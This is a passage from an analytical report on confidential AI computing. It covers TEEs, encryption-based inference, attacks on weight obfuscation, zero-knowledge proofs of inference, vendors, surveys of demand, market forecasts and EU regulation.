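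|---|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption, unencrypted weights | The company and the cloud provider | The hospital | The encryption is sound |
| Two-party computation | The company | The hospital | Both follow the protocol |
| Computation among three servers, with weights and prompts in shares | Any one server | The hospital and any one server | The servers do not collude |
| TEE with key release | The company and the cloud provider | The hospital and the cloud provider | The hardware and the attested software are sound |

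*From Models to Services* (2026) confirms that in the two-party setting, the client learns nothing about the weights beyond what the answers reveal. Three servers can hide the weights from all their operators, but this requires three operators that will not collude, which rules out renting all three machines from the same cloud provider.

Some designs give up the secrecy of the weights to gain speed. In a design from Zama, a company that sells encryption software, the client runs the attention and activation steps, and the server runs the matrix multiplications under encryption. The client and server exchange about 2 to 18 megabytes per token, depending on the model. But the client sees the input x and the output Wx of each multiplication by a weight matrix W. If W has 4,096 columns, the client can solve for every weight in it from 4,096 linearly independent inputs and their outputs. The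 design therefore suits a model whose weights are public or belong to the client.

Most of these systems are also weak against a dishonest provider, because they assume everyone follows the protocol. Das and colleagues found this assumption in 55 of the 62. A company that broke the protocol could run a different model, and the hospital would have no attestation to check. Misuse is also harder for the company to detect, because with homomorphic encryption only the hospital could decrypt a classifier's verdict, whereas a TEE can send the company an alert.

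### Splitting a model between a TEE and an ordinary GPU

Hybrid designs are meant to provide most of a GPU's speed without requiring the GPU to have its own TEE. A company might want this if its model runs on customers' phones or on accelerators without a confidential mode. The simplest designs keep a few sensitive layers in the processor's TEE and leave the rest exposed. Later ones disguise the exposed weights, for example by shuffling the columns of each matrix and multiplying every column by a secret number. The GPU multiplies the disguised matrices, and the TEE undoes the disguise in the result.

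Shuffling and scaling the columns of a weight matrix does not hide them well. Multiplying the column (3, 4) by 2 gives (6, 8), which is longer but points in the same direction. Many private models are fine-tuned versions of public ones, and fine-tuning barely changes the direction of most columns. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) describes an attack called ArrowMatch, which reverses the shuffle by matching each shuffled and scaled column to a column of the public model.

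The ArrowMatch team proposed a stronger disguise, ArrowCloak, which also adds a mask to the weights. The mask has low rank, meaning it combines only a few patterns. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (August 2026) broke ArrowCloak by exploiting its low-rank structure.

Such schemes are hard to repair without losing the speed they were built for. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, removing a fully random mask from the result takes about 16.8 million multiplications, as many as the GPU itself performs. Removing a mask of rank 16 takes about 131,000, less than 1% of that, but such a mask hides the weights with far less randomness.

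Designs that mask the data face the same problem. The TEE sends the GPU x + r, where r is random, and subtracts Wr from the returned W(x + r) to get Wx. Calculating Wr for a fresh r would take the TEE as much work as calculating Wx itself, so some designs prepare a few masks in advance and mix them. An attacker can then run the same prompt twice and subtract one masked vector from the other. This cancels x and leaves a mixture of the prepared masks, and enough of these mixtures reveal the subspace that contains all the masks. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) examines the weakness of precomputed masks.

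None of these methods of disguising has the mathematical backing of homomorphic encryption. A company with valuable weights would do better to use a GPU with a confidential mode where it can.

### Proving which model ran

Zero-knowledge proofs of inference let a company prove that a particular model produced an answer, without revealing the model's weights. The hospital could then detect whether the company had charged for its best model but run a cheaper one. The proofs don't hide the prompt from the company, which needs it in readable form to run the model and create the proof.

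Creating these proofs has become much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an older system, zkLLM, on Llama-2-7B and found that it took 388 seconds to create a proof and 2.4 seconds to check it. *Sable* (November 2026) takes about 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per weight and token, or roughly 20 milliseconds per token for a model with 32 billion weights. This is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM, partly because of a faster GPU. Sable does not yet hide the weights, but FlashProve does, and takes a similar amount of time per active weight.

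## Why confidential AI is sold as a product category of its own

CPUs have had TEEs since 2015, but for years hardly anyone used them to sell AI because CPUs run large models too slowly. GPUs were fast enough but had no confidential mode until 2023, and at first that mode covered only one H100 at a time. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, and a model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each needs 140 gigabytes, so the hospital could not run a model that large at full precision while keeping its prompts secret.

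Protected groups of GPUs removed that limit. VentureBeat describes NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, as the first platform to protect a whole rack. But a customer still has to assemble the protection from separate parts. NVIDIA's software for large models requires minimum versions of the GPU driver and firmware, plus an AMD or Intel processor with the right TEE. The hospital also has to check attestations from two chip makers, run a key service and adapt its model server to confidential mode. Vendors now do this work for customers and sell the result as "confidential AI".

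### Regulated firms with sensitive prompts

IDC, a market research firm, says cloud customers worry about a rogue administrator, a subpoena, or a breach of the provider that also exposes its customers. They seldom expect the provider itself to steal their data. A TEE protects well against a rogue administrator but less well against a government that can order the provider to tamper with its machines.

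The 2026 dispute over Anthropic's 30-day storage rule showed that large customers act on such worries. According to reports cited by Kerner, Nvidia moved sensitive work to its own models, and the defence contractor Booz Allen barred Anthropic's models from its proprietary cybersecurity work. Anthropic says it then developed an alternative to the rule with more than 100 customers in fields such as finance, health care, law and the public sector. These customers wanted control over their records, and the alternative gives them that control by letting them use their own storage and keys. A TEE is therefore only one way to meet that demand.

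### Model makers who sell into customers' data centres

Some hospitals cannot send patient records to any outside service, so they need diagnostic models to run on their own servers. A diagnostic company can sell to them only if it is willing to put its model's weights on a machine the hospital controls. Fortanix (2025), an American data security company, launched a product for this situation with NVIDIA on 27 October 2025. The model maker packages its encrypted model once and can send the same package to any number of customers. Fortanix's software checks the processor and GPU at each site before it releases the key that decrypts the model.

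Several model makers have adopted confidential AI. In Fortanix's sales material, an engineer at ElevenLabs, which makes speech models, says it lets governments, hospitals and banks run the company's models on their own servers. NVIDIA also names Deepgram, another speech company, as an adopter, and cites a project in which Dell and SpaceXAI protect model weights on customers' premises. Google offers its Gemini models on customers' own Blackwell machines, and IT-Online reports that the confidential mode protects both the customers' prompts and the models' code.

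VAST Data, which sells storage and data software, launched a rival product called DataEnclave on 22 September 2026. Gillin (2026), in *Vast Data launches confidential computing service for sensitive workloads*, reports that DataEnclave keeps the developer's base weights and the customer's fine-tuned weights under separate keys while both run together. If the hospital fine-tuned the diagnostic model, neither the hospital nor the model's developer would have to show its weights to the other.

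Fortanix claims that no administrator, cloud operator or privileged insider can access the weights. This claim is too strong for a machine on a customer's own site, because the customer can open the case and tamper with the memory bus. The product makes more sense for a speech model sold to a bank, which would risk a lawsuit for little gain by copying the model, than for a frontier model sold to a company or state that wants to copy it.

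### Governments that rely on foreign AI

A government that uses a foreign cloud mainly fears that the provider's home country might demand its data or that the provider might cut off the service. Vendors offer "sovereign AI" as the answer. A TEE makes the data harder to obtain but does nothing to keep the service running. The government also has to trust the companies that sign the attestations, which are NVIDIA and either Intel or AMD. All three are American, so a European ministry that wants independence from the United States gets only part of it.

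Some claims go beyond what the technology can do. When OPAQUE made an acquisition in May 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the company would offer "cryptographic proof of data residency" to national AI programmes. But an ordinary attestation does not show where a chip is, so someone the government trusts would have to vouch for the location.

Sellers also compete for these customers without relying on TEEs. Cohere signed a merger agreement with the German company Aleph Alpha on the day it launched its encrypted vaults, and the combined company will have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin. *Fortanix Brings Confidential Computing to Kubernetes Pods* (Blake, 2026) reports that Microsoft announced new controls for its sovereign cloud on 20 October 2026. They include a tamper-proof record of access to its systems and a tool that European partners oversee.

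### Rented-GPU firms that must earn trust

Neoclouds are companies that mainly rent out GPUs. Many are young, so a hospital has less reason to trust their promises than Microsoft's. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) tested the security of such companies as part of a wider review, and quotes the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's warning that "neoclouds have limited cybersecurity". Confidential computing lets a neocloud give customers evidence that their data is protected, instead of asking them to rely on its reputation.

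NVIDIA has an interest in helping neoclouds because they buy its GPUs. Sina lists neoclouds among the intended hosts for Confidential Bare Metal, which NVIDIA designed for developers of frontier models. On 12 November, Rafay Systems' *Rafay and Fortanix Help Neoclouds, Sovereign AI Clouds and Enterprises* (2026) announced software that lets a neocloud resell confidential AI as its own service.

The weak point is physical security, which attestation does not cover. A small company in a rented building may find physical security harder to prove than a large cloud provider does.

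### The sellers, layer by layer

| Layer | Example | Launch | Business model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | NVIDIA Confidential Bare Metal | 21 October 2026 | Sells GPUs with the confidential mode built in |
| Clouds | Microsoft's confidential H100 machines | 2024 | Rents machines by the hour |
| Attestation and keys | Fortanix Confidential AI, on customers' premises | 27 October 2025 | Sells software and key storage, installed or as an online service |
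| Data platforms | VAST DataEnclave | 22 September 2026 | Adds a capability to a larger platform |
| Model providers | Cohere Model Vault Encrypted | 16 September 2026 | Charges the same as for its ordinary vault |
| Specialist start-ups | OPAQUE | $24 million funding round in February 2026 | Sold a platform to businesses until October 2026 |

The layers overlap a good deal, and much of this market consists of a few companies recommending one another's products. Intel makes processors, runs an attestation service and, through its investment arm, owned part of OPAQUE. Fortanix works with NVIDIA, VAST and Rafay. According to *NVIDIA Releases Zero-Trust AI Factory Reference Architecture* (2026), Fortanix also contributed to a reference design that NVIDIA published in March 2026, as did Intel, Red Hat and Anjuna, another specialist.

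OPAQUE (2026) announced that NVIDIA, AMD, Intel, Anthropic and all the major cloud providers had "adopted and endorsed" confidential AI. Most of these companies sell it, so the list is better evidence of supply than of demand.

### Surveys of demand

In the largest survey, IDC questioned 600 IT managers in seven countries in July 2025. The Confidential Computing Consortium, whose members sell the technology, paid for the report, *Unlocking the Future of Data Security* (Bues, 2025). The report states that 75% of organisations "are already using" confidential computing, but 57% were only testing it.

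| | Finance | Health care | Government | Other industries | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 | 600 |
| In production | 37% | 29% | 21% | 8% | 18% |
| Piloting or testing | 58% | 64% | 73% | 48% | 57% |
| No active plans | 2% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 6% |

Even the 18% is probably too high for companies in general. Half the respondents came from the three sectors with the most sensitive data, and all of them helped to specify or develop systems that handle such data every week. In other industries, only 8% of organisations used confidential computing in production.

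Some answers also suggest that respondents overstated their plans. About 12% said they were not very or not at all familiar with confidential computing, but only 6% had no plans to use it. At least 6% therefore reported using, testing or planning to use something they barely knew. The survey covered confidential computing in general, which includes databases and blockchain systems as well as AI.

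The answers about obstacles are more useful, since the sponsor had little reason to exaggerate them. Of the respondents, 84.5% named the difficulty of checking attestations, 78% called confidential computing a niche technology with limited evidence behind it, and 68% feared becoming locked in to one cloud. Only 21% worried about speed. The hospital may well want the protection but not know how to verify it, so Fortanix and its competitors can sell help with verification.

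Fortanix commissioned its own survey from Atomik Research. Blake reports that, of 300 AI leaders, 93% were concerned about exposing prompts, models or data to infrastructure providers, and 44% were very confident that their data was protected during inference. Respondents could say they were concerned without committing to buy anything, so these figures are weak evidence of how many would pay.

### Deployments, money and traffic

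Apple is the best-known customer. It first ran Private Cloud Compute on its own chips. NVIDIA now says it is working with Apple and Google to run some new Apple Intelligence features on Blackwell GPUs in Google's cloud. This is strong evidence of demand, because Apple can build its own protected servers. Apple's users also have to trust more companies than before.

Smaller deployments are harder to assess. OPAQUE listed ServiceNow, Accenture, Encore Capital and Anthropic as customers, but a customer list doesn't show how much anyone used the product. Investors valued the company at about $300 million in February 2026, and it had raised a total of $55.5 million. These sums are respectable for a specialist company but tiny compared with what AI companies spend on GPUs.

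In October 2026 Anthropic acquired OPAQUE Systems, of which it had been a customer. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems*, reports an acquisition, while 三村 (2026), in *Anthropic、機密AI企業Opaque Systemsの技術・人材を獲得*, writes that Anthropic took on the team as OPAQUE moved to close its business. According to LeMagIT's *IA et informatique confidentielle* (2026), Anthropic wants to use the technology to secure the work of AI agents. The deal shows that a leading AI company values these skills, but OPAQUE's other customers may have to find a new supplier. A month earlier, OPAQUE had published the Weight Custody Manifest, intended for all model makers, including Anthropic's competitors.

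Few developers seem to choose confidential AI when they have alternatives, judging by traffic on OpenRouter. Miller estimates that providers running only in TEEs handle at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's roughly 25 trillion daily tokens, or about 125 billion. Until November, Phala alone handled much of that traffic.

OpenRouter is not typical of the whole market. It attracts developers who compare prices and switch models often, and a bank would be unwise to send secret records through a reseller. The figure also excludes Apple, Meta, Cohere's dedicated vaults and every model run on a customer's own site. It is good evidence that TEEs don't yet matter much in the general market for AI inference, but it provides little evidence about hospitals and banks.

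The supply of confidential GPUs is even harder to measure. Every Hopper and Blackwell data-centre GPU from NVIDIA can run in confidential mode, but there seems to be no public count of how many do. BriefGlance's *Corvex Achieves Confidential Computing Milestone on NVIDIA HGX B200 Systems* reports a claim by Corvex, a GPU cloud, that it was among the first to put a confidential HGX B200 system into production, on 3 March 2026. If that is true, protected groups of B200s were still rare more than a year after Blackwell servers began shipping. Demand for ordinary GPUs may be one reason. Nanos and colleagues write that "GPU supply has gone to zero", and a company that can already rent out every machine has little incentive to make some of them confidential.

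### Market estimates

Estimates of the confidential computing market in 2025 range from $5.6 billion, in 360iResearch's *Confidential Computing Market by Offering, Technology, Application, End User Industry, Deployment Model*, to $24.2 billion, in Fortune Business Insights' *Confidential Computing Market Size, Share & Industry Analysis*. The estimates in ABI Research's *Confidential Computing Market Size by Component Type*, Value Market Research's *Global Confidential Computing Market Size, Share, Trends & Growth Analysis Report 2026-2034* and SkyQuest's *Confidential Computing Market Size, Share, and Growth Analysis* fall between these. All five cover confidential computing as a whole, so none is an estimate for confidential AI alone.

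| Firm | 2025 | Forecast | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 360iResearch | $5.6 billion | $16 billion in 2032 | 16% |
| ABI Research | About $12 billion | $162 billion in 2032 | About 44% |
| Value Market Research | $15 billion | $1,233 billion in 2034 | 63% |
| SkyQuest | $22.6 billion | $1,076 billion in 2033 | 62% |
| Fortune Business Insights | $24.2 billion | $464 billion in 2034 | 35% |

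ABI Research gives only its forecast and a growth factor of more than 13, from which the table's 2025 figure and growth rate follow.

The firms measure different things. Fortune Business Insights counts hardware, cloud providers, system integrators, managed services and "Security & AI/ML Software Vendors", so a consultant's fee for setting up a confidential server could count as part of the market. 360iResearch divides the market by technology into homomorphic encryption, multi-party computation and quantum-resistant cryptography, according to *Confidential Computing Market by Offering*. None of these is a TEE, although the firm's list of companies, as GII reproduces it, includes Intel and AMD. The list also includes consultancies such as Capgemini and Wipro, and the telecoms company Telefónica.

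Market estimates depend even more on whether analysts count the whole machine or only the extra charge for confidentiality. Renting one of Microsoft's confidential H100 machines for a year costs about $61,000, the same as the ordinary machine, so it adds $61,000 to the market under the first method and nothing under the second. The firms don't explain in their public summaries which method they use, but totals in the tens of billions of dollars are hard to reach without counting chips and cloud machines that customers would have bought anyway.

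The figures are also unstable. An earlier edition of 360iResearch's report put the market at $6.1 billion in 2024 and $7.1 billion in 2025. The firm's newer estimate for 2025 is lower than its old one for 2024, even though it says the market is growing. Fortune Business Insights expects growth of 76% in 2026 and then an average of 35% a year. The trillion-dollar forecasts assume that growth of more than 60% a year continues for eight or nine years, and they are not a sound basis for planning.

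### Which laws mention data in use

Sales material often presents confidential computing as something the law requires. Blake, for example, writes that four EU laws "all require demonstrable protection of data in use". Only the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers banks, insurers and other financial firms, mentions data in use by name.

| EU law | What it requires for data being processed |
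|---|---|
| DORA | High standards of confidentiality for data "at rest, in use or in transit" |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Confidentiality of data that a product stores, transmits or "otherwise" processes; gives encryption at rest and in transit as examples |
| NIS2 Directive | Policies on cryptography and, where appropriate, encryption |
| AI Act | Suitable cybersecurity for high-risk systems and the most capable general-purpose models |

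DORA does not require a TEE. Its technical standards require financial firms to set rules for encrypting data in use "where necessary". If a firm can't encrypt data in use, it must process the data in a separate, protected environment or take equivalent measures. A TEE is a natural way to comply, but a bank could argue that its own locked and well-separated servers are enough.

The Consortium's survey found that DORA made 77% of respondents more likely to consider confidential computing, though two thirds of those were only "a little more likely". Only 100 of the 600 respondents worked in finance, and 165 were in France or Germany, the only EU countries surveyed. Most of those who said DORA influenced them therefore worked for organisations it does not directly cover, so the figure probably reflects general enthusiasm more than legal pressure.

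The hospital has to comply with more general rules. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires security appropriate to the risk and mentions encryption as one possible measure. Health privacy rules in the United States also call for encryption where it is reasonable, but do not single out data in use. A note from the EDPS, the EU's data protection supervisor, explains how confidential computing protects data during processing but does not require anyone to use it.

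IBM presents DORA as a chance to turn compliance costs into "strategic investments", and says confidential computing has an important role in doing so. NVIDIA is more cautious, telling customers that confidential computing "does not certify a workload by itself" and that they should check their whole system with their compliance staff.

### A lasting category or a default setting

The history of encryption suggests that confidential AI will become a standard feature. Companies once bought separate products to encrypt stored files, but Amazon has encrypted every new object in its main storage service by default since 2023, at no extra charge. Likewise, the hardware for confidential AI is already in the GPUs, Cohere and Microsoft charge nothing extra for it, and NVIDIA advertises that many models need no code changes. IBM's *Confidential computing solutions* already lists confidential AI alongside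 containers and key management.

Free software adds to the pressure on specialists. VAST's customers can check attestations with Trustee, which is free, or pay for Fortanix's service. On 19 October 2026, Fortanix added support for Confidential Containers, the open-source project that Trustee belongs to. As the free tools improve, a company that sells only attestation will find it harder to justify its price.

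A cloud provider cannot independently vouch for its own machines. If Microsoft runs the machine, checks the attestation and holds the key, the hospital still has to trust Microsoft, no matter how well the memory is encrypted. An outside key service avoids this, and it can apply the same policy at Microsoft, at Google and on the hospital's own machines. A customer's own site may have no cloud provider to supply the key release system, so the diagnostic company has to buy or build one. ABI Research's *Confidential Computing and AI* (2026) treats confidential AI as a market of its own, with separate layers for hardware, software and business platforms.

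Cloud providers also have reasons not to make confidential mode the default for every GPU. It slows software that hasn't been adapted for it and also slows traffic between servers, and a customer that trains models on public data would get little benefit in return.

Encrypted GPU memory links and signed reports will probably become ordinary features of rented machines, at least for inference, and few customers will pay extra for them. Independent attestation, key custody and audits could still be sold separately, because their value depends on the seller not being the cloud provider. These services would be a much smaller business than the market forecasts imply. Their best customers would be model makers who send their weights to data centers run by others, where current hardware protects the weights least.
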